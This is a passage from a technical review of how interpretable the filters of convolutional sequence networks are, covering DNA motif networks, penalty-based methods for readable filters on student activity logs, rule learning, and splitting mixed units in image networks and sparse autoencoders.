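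When ExplaiNN was trained to predict where 50 proteins bind, its accuracy levelled off at about 100 units. At that size, its accuracy was higher than that of three ordinary convolutional networks and close to DanQ's, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers. The proteins have 33 distinct types of binding pattern between them, of which ExplaiNN's filters recovered 19 with 100 units and 21 with 300.

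DanQ's filters also recovered 19 patterns, so ExplaiNN's advantage here is mainly that its final weights are easier to read. DanQ pools over blocks of 13, while the ordinary network with three convolutional layers pools over blocks of 3 and recovered fewer patterns. Koo and Eddy's results would predict this difference, though DanQ also has more than three times as many filters.

The units can still duplicate one another. Several of them matched the motif of the protein CTCF, and some of these had negative weights for predicting where CTCF binds. Novakovsky and colleagues resolved this apparent contradiction by multiplying the weights by the units' outputs and finding that the contributions were negligible.

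How much accuracy a network loses by keeping its filters apart depends on whether the patterns interact. On fruit-fly enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise gene activity, ExplaiNN's predictions had correlations of 0.61 and 0.71 with the measured activity of two kinds of enhancer. DeepSTARR, an ordinary network with four convolutional layers, reached 0.68 and 0.74. Unlike ExplaiNN's output, DeepSTARR's also depended on the distance between two different motifs. Such interactions may matter less for DNA accessibility in immune cells, where ExplaiNN's performance came within 1% to 2% of a more complex network's.

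When Novakovsky and colleagues set filters to known motifs and kept them fixed, networks with up to 1,492 motifs performed much worse than one with 300 trainable filters. When they let training adjust the filters, accuracy nearly recovered, but more than 35% of the filters no longer matched their original motifs. One filter that started as the TFAP2C motif ended up resembling the EBF1 motif, so a filter's starting label can't be relied on after training.

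Separate units also don't guarantee accurate motifs. Tseng and colleagues found that filters from ExplaiNN and a standard network resembled the true motifs less closely than filters from their own network, which penalises filters for overlapping.

### Reading the unmatched filters

Most published filters come from networks without these safeguards. *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets* reports that, on average, 29 of 320 first-layer filters matched known motifs, while 177 were "informative for predictions". The researchers take the difference as a sign that the networks found new motifs.

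In that study, "informative" means only that a filter's activation varied. A filter could meet this standard without affecting any prediction. The remaining 143 filters gave a constant output, which with ReLU usually means zero. If the 29 matched filters were all active, about 148 active filters remain unexplained.

Many of these are probably fragments. The networks used Basset's code and had three convolutional layers with ReLU and pooling. Basset's first layer pools over blocks of only 3. In Koo and Eddy's artificial data, 76% of filters matched nothing in the database with pooling blocks of 2, and 55% with blocks of 4, even though the database contained every planted motif. A low match rate can therefore occur without any unknown motifs. The Basset experiment supports this, since changing only the activation function let many more filters match known motifs.

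Others could be mixtures, hidden because the researchers averaged each filter's windows. Some may well be new motifs. Different checks would help to separate these cases:

- If two filters hold parts of one motif, their strongest windows should often occur at a fixed distance from each other.
- If a filter is mixed, clustering its windows should produce separate patterns.
- A new motif should reappear when the network is retrained from other seeds, and should appear whole in a design that favours whole motifs.

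The islet researchers' 1,000 networks can already be used to test whether a pattern recurs. FOXA1's motif matched a filter in 838 of them and CTCF's in 833. A pattern that matches no known motif would be a much stronger candidate for a new one if it recurred in hundreds of networks than if it appeared in only one.

Wider filters gave more matches in the islet networks, but fewer of the filters were active. The extra matches may mean that narrow filters cut motifs short, although a longer pattern is also easier to match with statistical confidence. Training data can also leave motifs incomplete. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* (2026) compares AI-TAC, a network for immune cells, with a version trained on more detailed measurements. The newer version found clear motifs that AI-TAC had missed or only partly detected. The researchers looked for these motifs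 in sequences that the newer version predicted better, which favours that version. They also identified the motifs from the importance of single letters rather than from filters.

### What carries over to text and logs

No published study seems to have repeated these comparisons on words or logged events. Thompson and colleagues used an exponential activation in a protein network, which shows that the function works outside DNA, but all the match rates above come from DNA. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a 2026 review by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, also states that whole motifs emerge reliably only with strong constraints such as large pooling blocks or highly non-linear activations. This is not independent confirmation, because Koo is the review's senior author.

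Heavy pooling can stop a network from assembling fragments in later layers, but it doesn't limit each filter to one pattern. The explanation based on pooling should apply to any sequence, including text. The standard text classifier pools as heavily as possible, keeping one score per filter for the whole text, so its readout has no information about whether two fragments were adjacent. Jacovi and colleagues still found mixed filters in this design.

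Even the effect on fragments may be weaker in text, because a single word such as "refund" is rare and informative, whereas three letters of DNA occur everywhere by chance. A text network can therefore do well by adding up the scores of single words, without any filter learning a whole phrase. In Libovický's experiments on movie reviews, adding filters wider than one word improved accuracy by less than five points.

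In Gong and Ji's question classifier, the second layer had far fewer filters that fitted no single label than the first layer did, which hints that text networks also assemble patterns in later layers. But the second layer's broader windows alone could make its n-grams easier to assign to one class.

### Choosing the settings

For a network whose filters people will read, the DNA results suggest these starting points:

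| Setting | Starting point | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling after the first layer | Blocks at least as long as the filter, or the whole sequence if order between patterns doesn't matter | Later layers lose order and spacing |
| Filter width | The longest pattern you expect | More weights to train, and more slots that may hold irrelevant events |
| Number of filters | Several times the number of patterns you expect, increased until validation accuracy levels off | Duplicates and filters that learn nothing |
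| Activation | Exponential in the first layer, ReLU afterwards | Outputs can become very large, and large starting weights reduce the match rate |
| Separate network per filter | Use it if patterns contribute independently | Lower accuracy if different patterns interact |

Pooling and the exponential are alternatives to some extent. If the order of patterns matters, as it often does in logs, the exponential with light pooling is a sensible first choice. Koo and Ploenzke recommend using the exponential in only one layer. They also found that multiplying the score by a constant before taking the exponential worked reliably only for constants between 0.5 and 2.

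An unconstrained network is also worth training, to measure how much accuracy the readable one loses. Nagai and colleagues note that searches over designs routinely produce several networks with similar accuracy, so one of them may be readable. Novakovsky and colleagues suggest comparing the readable and unconstrained networks to find out whether interactions between patterns matter.

For text or logs, a small planted-pattern test is a sensible precaution. One way to run it is to shuffle the events in real logs, insert a few known sequences such as "login, open, write, logout", and train each candidate design to detect them. Some of the sequences should share events, because a network can recognise a sequence with unique events from just part of it.

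## Training filters to hold one readable pattern each

Pooling and activation functions influence a filter's pattern only indirectly. Researchers have also constrained the weights directly, usually by adding penalties to the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. The loss ordinarily measures only how wrong the predictions are. A penalty raises it when the weights are hard to read, and the penalty's coefficient sets how much readability matters compared with accuracy.

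A penalty can target filters that mix several patterns or sets of filters that detect the same pattern, but few methods address both problems.

### One event in each slot

Jiang and Bosch wanted filters that people could read like the output of *sequential pattern mining*, which searches logs for frequent runs of events. Mining tends to return far too many patterns and to favour common ones, so it can miss a rare sequence that matters, such as one typical of a small group of students. A network with 25 filters returns only 25 patterns, and training selects them for how well they predict a student's next action.

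For logs with one event per step, they added two penalties. If $W_{pnj}$ is the weight of filter $p$ for event $j$ in slot $n$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha \sum_{p,n}\Big(1 - \sum_j W_{pnj}\Big)^2 + \beta \sum_{p,n,j} |W_{pnj}|$$

The first penalty pushes the weights in each slot to sum to 1. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes every weight towards 0. Each slot should end up with one weight near 1 and the rest near 0, so that a width-3 filter can be read as a sequence of three events.

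The penalties don't quite guarantee that each slot settles on a single event. If a slot's weights are nonnegative and sum to $s$, the L1 penalty is $\beta s$ however the weights are divided. With the coefficients that Jiang and Bosch chose, $\alpha = 0.075$ and $\beta = 0.0075$, the combined penalty is lowest at $s = 0.95$. A slot that splits 0.95 evenly between open and login gets exactly the same penalty as one that gives it all to open. The penalties discourage negative weights, but only the prediction error can make training choose one event over a mixture.

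When several events can share a step, Jiang and Bosch use a different penalty, which is zero only for weights of exactly 0 or 1:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \gamma \sum_{p,n,j} |W_{pnj}^2 - W_{pnj}|$$

A slot can then hold any number of 1s, as it should if events can be simultaneous. (Combining this penalty with the one on each slot's sum would close the gap described above, because a slot of 0s and 1s that sums to 1 contains exactly one 1.)

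Between 0 and 1, the penalty is highest at a weight of 0.5, so it pulls a weight that starts near 0 back to 0 unless the prediction error pushes the weight past 0.5. If such a penalty applies from the start, training can settle on filters that satisfy it but are useless for prediction. Jiang and Bosch often saw their models satisfy the penalties immediately and then get stuck. They therefore used a *warm-up*, training without penalties for five epochs (passes through the training data) and then raising the penalty coefficients steadily over the next ten.

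To judge the patterns, they froze the filters and predicted grades from their scores. For comparison, they took the 25 most frequent patterns of the same length found by a mining program called CM-SPAM. One dataset, EPM, covers 100 students in a digital design course at the University of Genoa, and the other, OULAD, covers seven Open University courses. These are the average correlations between predicted and actual grades, calculated from their results for each session or course:

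| Source of the patterns | EPM | OULAD |
|---|---|---|
| CM-SPAM | 0.232 | 0.387 |
| Constrained filters, no warm-up | 0.321 | 0.440 |
| Constrained filters, with warm-up | 0.362 | 0.474 |
| Unconstrained filters | 0.315 | 0.474 |

Jiang and Bosch report average gains over CM-SPAM of 0.131 for EPM and 0.101 for OULAD. Their table gives 0.130 for EPM but only 0.086 for OULAD, or 0.099 without the course they used for tuning.

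The unconstrained filters also beat CM-SPAM on both datasets, so most of the gain seems to come from training the filters to predict, not from making them readable. On OULAD, the constraints did not worsen results on average. The constrained filters did better on EPM, but this is weak evidence because each session's test set has at most about 33 students, which gives a correlation a standard error of about 0.15. These comparisons also concern grades, but the penalties compete with accuracy at predicting the next action, so any loss should appear in next-action accuracy first.

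The paper shows a few randomly chosen constrained filters, which have the intended structure. It doesn't report how many of the 75 slots ended up with a single event.

### Responding only to a complete match

A filter of 0s and 1s still gives partial scores. If two of its three events match, it scores 2, and the readout weights determine how much that score affects the output. Pinto and Paquette removed both the partial scores and the learned readout weights in their network for detecting students who *game the system*, which means getting through exercises in tutoring software by guessing or extracting answers from hints.

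The data come from 59 students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 short records of their actions and marked 6.8% as gaming. Each action has a set of yes-or-no features, such as whether the student asked for help or entered an answer similar to the last one. Earlier researchers had asked an expert to reason aloud about such records and turned the reasoning into 13 patterns. In one pattern, the student clicks through the hints to the last one, enters a wrong answer, and then enters a similar wrong answer.

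Pinto and Paquette used four penalties to push their filters towards patterns of this kind:

1. The 0-or-1 penalty from Jiang and Bosch.
2. A penalty on steps with many positive features.
3. A penalty on steps that require more than one type of action out of help request, correct attempt and incorrect attempt.
4. A penalty on features that can't occur together, such as one that describes a help request and one that describes an attempt.

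The last two deal with weights on impossible inputs. Such weights made the character filters in Google's language model hard to read, and here they would stop a filter from ever matching.

The network max-pools each filter's score to get $f_p$, divides it by the sum of the filter's weights, and passes the result through a steep S-shaped function $\sigma$:

$$z_p = \frac{f_p}{\sum_{n,j}|W_{pnj}|} \qquad a_p = \sigma\big(t\,(z_p - 0.99)\big)$$

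The ratio $z_p$ reaches 1 only if every feature with a weight of 1 is present. A large $t$ makes $a_p$ almost zero when $z_p$ is clearly below 1. The network's output is close to the largest $a_p$, so one complete match is enough to flag a student, and partial matches are never enough. These filters are also easier to read than ordinary ones, because the threshold is part of the design and no filter can cancel another without negative readout weights, which this network doesn't have.

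A steep function makes training difficult because it is flat almost everywhere, so small changes to the weights don't change the error and there is no gradient to follow. Pinto and Paquette began with an ordinary readout layer and gradually replaced it with the matching layer. They introduced the penalties one at a time, with the 0-or-1 penalty last, because the weights could hardly change once it applied.

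Training still stalled, so they divided it into 50 *eras* of 200 epochs each. After each era they saved the filters and gave new random weights to empty filters and to those with a precision below 0.3. (Precision is the share of a filter's matches that really are gaming.)

With 2,048 filters per era, this produced 102,400 filters, which they reduced as follows:

| Step | Filters left |
|---|---|
| All filters from 50 eras | 102,400 |
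| Precision above 0.3 | 25,981 |
| Duplicates removed | 1,359 |
| Special cases of a more general pattern removed | 210 |
| Best-performing set on validation data | 132 |

Pinto and Paquette find the amount of repetition surprising and suggest that the constraints may be too restrictive. But part of the repetition comes from their procedure, which passed successful filters unchanged from one era to the next and saved them each time.

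On the test data, the 132 patterns reached a kappa of 0.319, where kappa measures agreement with the expert's labels beyond chance. Earlier results were 0.330 for the 13 expert patterns, 0.218 for a machine-learned model, and 0.376 for a set of simple classifiers using features derived from the expert's reasoning. The 132 patterns and the expert patterns may not have been tested on exactly the same records, since Pinto and Paquette kept only records with exactly five actions.

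The network appears to have overfit to some extent, meaning that it learned quirks of the training data, although the paper concludes that it did not. Its kappa fell from 0.541 on the training data to 0.319 on the test data, a drop of 0.222, while the kappa of the expert patterns dropped by only 0.100.

The network learned none of the expert patterns. Turning a learned pattern into an expert one requires switching an average of 13.5 features on or off. Learned patterns have 12.0 positive features on average, against 4.9 for expert patterns of the same length, which accounts for about seven of those changes. Patterns with more positive features match fewer records, which helps explain why the network had slightly higher precision than the expert patterns (0.324 against 0.307) but found fewer of the students who were gaming (42% against 53%).

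Some of the extra features may be redundant. One learned pattern, for example, matches only if a student repeated a step, did not read the error message and did not switch context. If students who repeat a step rarely switch context, the last condition adds almost nothing. Deleting one feature at a time and checking which records then match would show which conditions matter.

### Exact explanations can still be long

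Pinto and Paquette call their network fully interpretable. They mean that its weights have a clear meaning, that the weights account for everything it has learned, and that people can use them to build explanations that are both faithful and understandable. The design ensures the first two properties, but whether people understand an explanation depends partly on its length.

When the network flags a student, one matching pattern, with about 12 conditions, explains why. Explaining why it did not flag a student requires ruling out all 132 patterns, which have roughly 1,600 conditions in total, compared with about 66 for the 13 expert patterns.

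The paper leaves tests with people and a study of what each penalty contributes to future work. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks For Learner Modeling*, Pinto, Paquette and Bosch had planned to have about 100 people predict the network's output, and to vary the number of filters they saw. This is a sensible way to find out when an exact explanation becomes too long to use. They also planned to ask an expert whether each learned pattern made sense. Pinto (2025) continued the project in a doctoral dissertation, *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*.

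### Writing out the alternatives

A filter that holds several patterns is not a problem if it lists them. Collery, Bonnard and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-based classification rule learning for sequential data*, replaced the sum of slot scores with a logical rule, which they slide along the sequence in the same way as a filter:

1. Each slot has a learned list of events that it accepts.
2. Each of several AND units requires a match in certain slots.
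3. The window matches if at least one AND unit is satisfied.
4. The sequence belongs to the positive class if any window matches. (In a second version, the match must occur at particular positions.)

With inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$ that are all 0 or 1, the two operations are

$$\text{OR} = \min\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i,\ 1\Big) \qquad \text{AND} = 1 - \min\Big(\sum_i w_i (1 - x_i),\ 1\Big)$$

The weights select the inputs that matter. AND counts how many of the selected inputs are missing, and equals 1 only if none are. During training the weights can take any value between 0 and 1. Rounding them afterwards turns the network into a printable rule, and the printed rule makes exactly the same predictions. To keep rules short, Collery and colleagues penalised the number of conditions and removed weights that were small compared with the largest.

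Tests of the method used sets of 1,000 random sequences of the letters A to F. One rule was that B must be directly followed by D. With balanced classes, a three-slot window and weights removed from epoch 30 onward, all ten runs classified every test sequence correctly and used exactly two conditions.

Another rule required either A and C at two given positions or B and C at two others. On this rule, the position-specific version with a six-slot window and the same schedule averaged 96.8% balanced accuracy and 7.6 conditions, although four conditions would have been enough. At least one of the runs with weight removal found the exact rule, so the method can separate two patterns but doesn't do so reliably.

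The method failed when positive sequences were rare. With 1.5% or 3.6% positives, which meant only about 9 or 22 positive training sequences, every version learned an empty rule that never matches. Collery and colleagues also kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy, and an empty rule is right about 98.5% or 96.4% of the time. Choosing by balanced accuracy instead might help. This failure matters for security and failure logs, where the events of interest are often at least as rare.

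The real dataset contains 949 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The task was to separate one category of inactive peptides, which made up 79% of the data, from the rest. One of the more concise settings reached 91.0% accuracy and 82.0% balanced accuracy, with 97 conditions on average. An earlier method that doesn't produce rules had reached about 92% accuracy.

One rule in the paper matches any of nine amino acids, then three of any kind, then any of ten. If all 20 amino acids were equally common, it would match more than nine in ten random peptides of average length. The rule is exact, but it is hard to say what pattern it describes, and the few peptides that don't match may be more informative than the ones that do.

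### Penalising filters that overlap

Tseng and colleagues designed a penalty for the other fault, where several filters share or repeat one pattern. Their network, ARGMINN, predicts protein binding and similar measurements from DNA. At each position $i$, the penalty finds the filter $a$ with the highest activation. It then looks for any other filter $b$ that is active at a nearby position $j$, where the two windows overlap, and adds

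$$A_{j,b} \times \lVert W_a^{\text{overlap}} \rVert_1 \times \lVert W_b^{\text{overlap}} \rVert_1$$

Here $A_{j,b}$ is the activation of filter $b$, and the other two factors are the sums of each filter's absolute weights in the slots that cover the shared letters. The product is zero if either filter has no weight on those letters. The network also has an L1 penalty, and both penalties stay at zero for the first 10 of 40 epochs.

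This discourages two filters from learning the same motif or interleaved parts of one. Tseng and colleagues note that one filter can still learn the left half of a long motif and another the right half, since the halves share no letters.

They also say that the penalty makes each filter learn a single motif, but nothing in the formula does this directly. The penalty compares different filters, so a filter that holds two motifs adds no penalty by itself. Moving two motifs into the same filter would remove any penalty between them.

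Tseng and colleagues tested ARGMINN on six sets of random DNA with planted motifs and five sets of measurements from human cells. They compared it with ExplaiNN, which processes each filter separately, and with a standard convolutional network. These are totals over the datasets, counting a motif once for each dataset it appears in:

| Result | ARGMINN | Standard network | ExplaiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
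| Planted motifs found, of 11 listed | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Matches to those motifs | 11 | 18 | 25 |
| Patterns that match no planted motif | 0 | 22 | 13 |
| Relevant motifs found in human DNA, of 18 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| Patterns that match no relevant motif | 9 | 12 | 12 |

ARGMINN learned each planted motif once and no other patterns. In human DNA, it found more motifs than the others but had nearly as many unexplained patterns. It also learned the CTCF motif three times in each of two datasets. The penalty discourages repetition but doesn't prevent it, so some can remain after training if it improves the predictions.

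The tests provide little evidence about mixed filters. The planted-motif networks had eight filters for two or three motifs at most, so they had no shortage of filters. The researchers also averaged each filter's strongest windows, which would hide a mixture. The standard network was easy to beat on readability because it pooled only after its third convolutional layer, and Koo and Eddy had found that first-layer filters learn fragments in networks with that design.

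ARGMINN also has unusual attention-based later layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. But when Tseng and colleagues added the penalties to the standard network, its filters also showed clean motifs without repetition, which is good evidence that the penalties themselves help.

Learning whole motifs also made ARGMINN harder to fool. Tseng and colleagues took sequences without the motif and inserted short strings that strongly activated the standard network's filters. That network's accuracy fell from 88% to 55%. Jacovi and colleagues had suggested a similar attack for text but had not tried it. ARGMINN resisted the attack because a string that strongly activates one of its filters looks like the real motif.

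### Slots as probabilities

Park, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Convolutions for Joint Modeling of Regulatory Motifs and Sequence Activity Readouts*, require the weights in each slot to form a probability distribution over the four DNA letters. Each filter's slot scores are then those of a position weight matrix, a standard motif model, so the filter can be read without averaging windows. On 2,440 DNA sequences tested in liver cells, their network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with measured activity, compared with 0.42 for the best conventional network they found. Of the 512 filters in their network, 506 matched known motifs.

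The constraint sets the arbitrary baseline of each column in the slot-score table. Any table can meet it by adding the right constant to each column, so it doesn't limit which n-grams a filter prefers and can't prevent the filter from mixing several patterns.

### The two server-log patterns under each method

The server-log filter holds both "open, write" and "login, logout". Of the three example sessions, the network should flag "login, open, write, write, logout" and "login, logout", but ignore "login, open, logout".

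The intended solution has two filters, one for each pair, in which each slot responds to one event with a weight of 1. After max-pooling, the filters' scores are 2 and 1 for the long session, 1 and 1 for "login, open, logout", and 0 and 2 for "login, logout". With equal readout weights, the last two sessions tie because two half matches count as much as one full match. Readout weights of 1 and 2, with a constant of −3.5, classify all three sessions correctly.

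A single filter could instead split its weight between open and login in slot 1, and between write and logout in slot 2, without increasing the penalties. This filter gives "open, logout" the same score as the two real patterns, so it also responds to the session that should be ignored. The resulting prediction error pushes training towards two filters. If "open, logout" never occurred on this server, nothing would force training to separate the patterns.

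The matching layer turns half matches into zeros, so the same two filters classify the sessions correctly without readout weights. A filter combining both patterns would have four weights of 1 and need a score of 4 to match. Each slot can hold only one event, so the filter's score could never exceed 2 and it would never respond to any input. This design therefore enforces one pattern per filter.

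**Logical rules.** Each slot in Collery and colleagues' window has one list of accepted events, which all the AND units share. To accept "open, write" and "login, logout", a two-slot window would need the lists "open or login" and "write or logout", which also accept "open, logout" and "login, write". A four-slot window can keep the pairs separate by accepting either open in slot 1 and write in slot 2, or login in slot 3 and logout in slot 4. As this window slides along the padded session, it finds either pair anywhere and rejects "login, write". A filter that adds up slot scores can't accept both pairs while rejecting both "open, logout" and "login, write".

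Suppose one filter has weights of 2 for open and 3 for write, and another has 3 for login and 2 for logout. In the long session, the second filter scores 3 on "login, open", from the login alone. One position later, the first filter scores 5 on "open, write". Both windows cover the open event, and each filter has a total weight of 2 in the slot that covers it, so this adds 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 to the overlap penalty. A bias of −4.5 in each filter would remove the half match, and therefore the conflict.

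The original mixed filter has no overlap penalty on its own, and the L1 penalty doesn't favour splitting it either. Once training sets the mixed filter's two irrelevant weights of −2 to zero, its absolute weights add up to 10, the same total as for the two clean filters combined.

With equal background frequencies, a single filter can assign probabilities of 70% to login and 26% to open in slot 1, and 70% to write and 26% to logout in slot 2. If the remaining two events in each slot get 3.5% and 0.5%, the filter ranks all 16 pairs in the same order as the original filter, with "login, write" at the top.

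The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Alternatives in one filter | Absence of an event | Partial matches | One pattern per filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Bosch, one event per slot | Possible if a slot splits its weight | No | Count | Encouraged, if the data contain recombinations |
| Jiang and Bosch, 0 or 1 | Several events per slot | No | Count | Not encouraged |
| Pinto and Paquette | No, each needs its own filter | Only if a feature records it | Ignored | Enforced |
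| Collery and colleagues | Yes, written out | Only by listing all other events | Ignored | Not required |
| Tseng and colleagues | Yes, but hidden in the weights | Yes, with negative weights | Count | Encourages one filter per pattern instead |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, as probabilities | Yes, with low probabilities | Count | Not encouraged |

Filters trained with the strictest methods also can't suppress near matches. With weights limited to 0 and 1, a praise filter could require "really" before "pleased" or accept any word there, but it couldn't penalise "not".

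### What readable filters cost

The effect on accuracy depends on whether the useful information consists of a few distinct patterns. Tseng and colleagues found that ARGMINN was the most accurate of their three networks on all six sets of planted motifs, where nothing else was informative. On the five human datasets, its accuracy averaged 74.8%, compared with 75.3% for the standard network and 75.9% for ExplaiNN. They attribute the lower accuracy to signals such as letter composition and very rare motifs, which improve predictions but are hard to read as patterns.

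Restricting how filters combine can hurt performance much more. Tseng and colleagues prove that ExplaiNN can't learn a rule such as "A with B, or C with D, but no other pair", because it adds up a separate score for each motif. The same argument applies to recombined n-grams. The scores of AB and CD add up to the same total as those of AC and BD, so no threshold can accept both right pairs and reject both wrong ones. On artificial data that required the two halves of a motif to match in the right order and orientation, ExplaiNN reached 73.4% accuracy and ARGMINN 90.9%.

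A constraint can also improve accuracy, especially with little data, because it leaves the network fewer ways to fit noise. This might explain part of the gain that Park and colleagues report. But their best conventional network had five convolutional layers and their constrained network had one, so the gain doesn't come from the constraint alone. They advise testing the constraint as one option when designing a network, since it won't always help.

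Pinto and Paquette's paper doesn't compare their constrained network with an unconstrained one trained on the same features, so how much the constraint reduces accuracy, if at all, is unknown. The clearest drawbacks are the 50 eras of training and the long list of patterns. Forcing each filter to hold one pattern doesn't make the task simpler. If there are many ways to game a tutoring system, the network needs more filters instead of more complex weights in each filter.

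All these methods use one-hot codes or yes-or-no features, where each weight belongs to a named event or feature. With word embeddings, each weight applies to one entry of a word's vector rather than to a word. One could apply the penalties to the slot-score table instead, but words with similar vectors would still get similar scores, so at best a slot would accept a group of related words.

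## Mixed units in deeper networks and current language models

The filters discussed so far take events as input, encoded as one-hot codes or embeddings. A filter in a second convolutional layer also slides along the sequence and adds up a score, but its input at each position is the outputs of the first-layer filters. Each of those outputs depends on a whole n-gram, so a single event no longer has a fixed score in a slot.

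Take the two clean server-log filters from the last section, one with weights of 2 for open and 3 for write, the other with 3 for login and 2 for logout, and both with a bias of −4.5 and ReLU. A second-layer unit adds their outputs:

| Pair | Open–write filter | Login–logout filter | Second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, write | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| login, logout | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| open, logout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
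| login, write | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No slot-score table can produce the last column, because the two recombined pairs would need the same total as the two original pairs. Here the recombined pairs total 0 and the originals total 1. The unit is mixed but accepts no recombined n-grams, so mixing should be less of a problem in later layers than in the first.

Two layers of width-3 filters cover five words at a time. With the vocabulary of Kim's movie-review dataset, there are about 2 × 10²¹ possible five-word sequences, too many to score individually. The second-layer weights show how a unit combines the first-layer filters, but this helps only if those filters have reliable labels.

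### Activating examples and attribution

Without a table, analysts usually start from *activating examples*, the stretches of real data that give a unit its highest scores. The earlier warnings about short lists and thresholds also apply to these examples, and the stretches are longer. After an attention layer, a unit's score may depend on all the text before it, because attention can bring in information from anywhere earlier in the text.

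*Attribution* divides a unit's score among its inputs for one particular example. A simple version multiplies each input $x_i$ by the gradient, the rate at which the score $s$ changes with that input:

$$a_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

In a first-layer filter, the gradient for a slot's entries is the slot's weight vector, so the attributions for one event sum exactly to its slot score. Attribution therefore extends slot scores to deeper layers, but there the result depends on the example, because ReLU switches different parts of the network on and off for different examples.

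For "open, write", the second-layer unit above has attributions of 2 for open and 3 for write. These add up to 5 rather than the unit's output of 0.5 because the formula leaves out the bias of −4.5. For "open, logout", every attribution is zero, so the method doesn't show that the pair contains half of each pattern.

Attributing the score to the first-layer filters works better. It gives (0.5, 0) for "open, write" and (0, 0.5) for "login, logout". An analyst can cluster these vectors in the same way as vectors of slot scores.

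### Splitting a mixed channel in an image network

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used such attributions to split mixed units after training. They worked on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into classes. In an image network, a *channel* is one filter's output across the whole image. The method has five steps:

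1. **Find channels that matter to several classes.** Attribute each class score to the channels in the layer. A channel is relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the total attribution in more than 75% of that class's training images.
2. **Check whether the classes use the channel for the same reason.** For each class, attribute the channel's activation to the channels in the previous layer and average the results over the images. This gives one vector per class. The channel counts as mixed if two of these vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two breeds of dog might share a channel because they have similar ears, and their vectors would then be similar.
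3. **Make three copies of the channel** in an extra layer.
4. **Delete some of each copy's weights.** If $r_{1,i}$ and $r_{2,i}$ are the two classes' average attributions for channel $i$ in the previous layer, copy 1 loses its weight from that channel when $\rho\, r_{2,i} > r_{1,i}$. Copy 2 follows the reverse rule, and copy 3 loses every weight that either of the others lost. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is set automatically to make copies 1 and 2 respond as differently as possible on training images.
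5. **Rebuild the original channel** by adding copies 1 and 2 and subtracting copy 3.

The subtraction is needed because copies 1 and 2 both contain the weights that the two patterns share. If $A$ and $B$ are the contributions specific to each pattern and $R$ is the shared part, then $(A + R) + (B + R) - R = A + B + R$. This works only if no ReLU comes between the copies and the sum.

One channel responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. After the split, one copy responded to clocks much as the original had and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the other did the opposite. These are the averages for all the mixed channels in the layer, measured on new images as a percentage of the original channel's activation:

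| Images | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The separation is clear, but after copy 3 is subtracted, the rows add up to 105% and 104% instead of 100%. The deletion rule may explain the excess. If a channel in the previous layer lowers the activation equally for both classes, $r_{1,i}$ and $r_{2,i}$ are equal and negative. With $\rho$ below 1, both deletion conditions then hold, so all three copies lose the weight for that channel and the rebuilt activation is too high. Anyone who reuses the method should check that the rebuilt channel matches the original.

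Hesse and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, considered only two patterns at a time, and didn't report how many channels were mixed. Deleting the same number of weights at random would have been a useful control. For language models, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, described earlier, splits a neuron's weights without needing classes.

### What a version for sequences would need

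The image method finds candidates by class, so it would miss the Yelp filter, whose two families of phrases both predict a positive review. A version for sequences should instead start from clusters of n-grams and keep the slots separate. Hesse and colleagues sum attributions over all positions in an image, and the same sum over a sequence could not distinguish "open, write" from "write, open".

With one-hot codes, the same idea can split even a first-layer filter. In the original server-log filter, only "open, write" uses the weights for open in slot 1 and write in slot 2, and only "login, logout" uses those for login in slot 1 and logout in slot 2. Neither pair uses the two weights of −2, so all three copies keep them:

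| Pair | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Rebuilt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open, write | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| login, logout | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| open, logout | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| login, write | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Each copy now has one clean pattern and would reject both recombined pairs if it had its own threshold of 4.5. But the network adds the copies together, so "login, write" still scores 6 and sets off an alert. Someone who labelled the copies but forgot the addition would mispredict the network's behaviour. Removing the unwanted response would require giving each copy its own threshold, which changes the network.

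The addition also has to come before max-pooling. In the session "login, open, write, write, logout", copy 1 reaches 5 and copy 2 reaches 3, but at different positions. Pooling them separately and then adding gives 8 instead of the original 5.

Word embeddings make a mixed filter harder to split cleanly. Both families of phrases generally use the same embedding entries, so deleting a weight affects both. We can still split the slot-score table, but the resulting tables may no longer correspond to any filter over those embeddings.

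### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Splitting one unit at a time isn't enough if each pattern is spread over many units, as can happen in superposition. Each pattern then corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space, and these directions can overlap.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* proves how much a small network can gain from letting features overlap. The network compresses many features into $d$ units and then tries to restore them with the output function $t^m$. It can restore about $d$ features' worth of information without overlap, and about $d^m$, up to a constant factor, with overlap if each feature is rare enough. For ten units and a cubic function, overlap raises the number from about ten to on the order of a thousand. There is no such gain if the output function is linear.

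Sparse autoencoders, like the one trained on Borzoi, try to undo the overlap. They turn a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer, mostly inactive list of features $\mathbf{h}$ and then rebuild the activations from it:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_e \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_d \mathbf{h}$$

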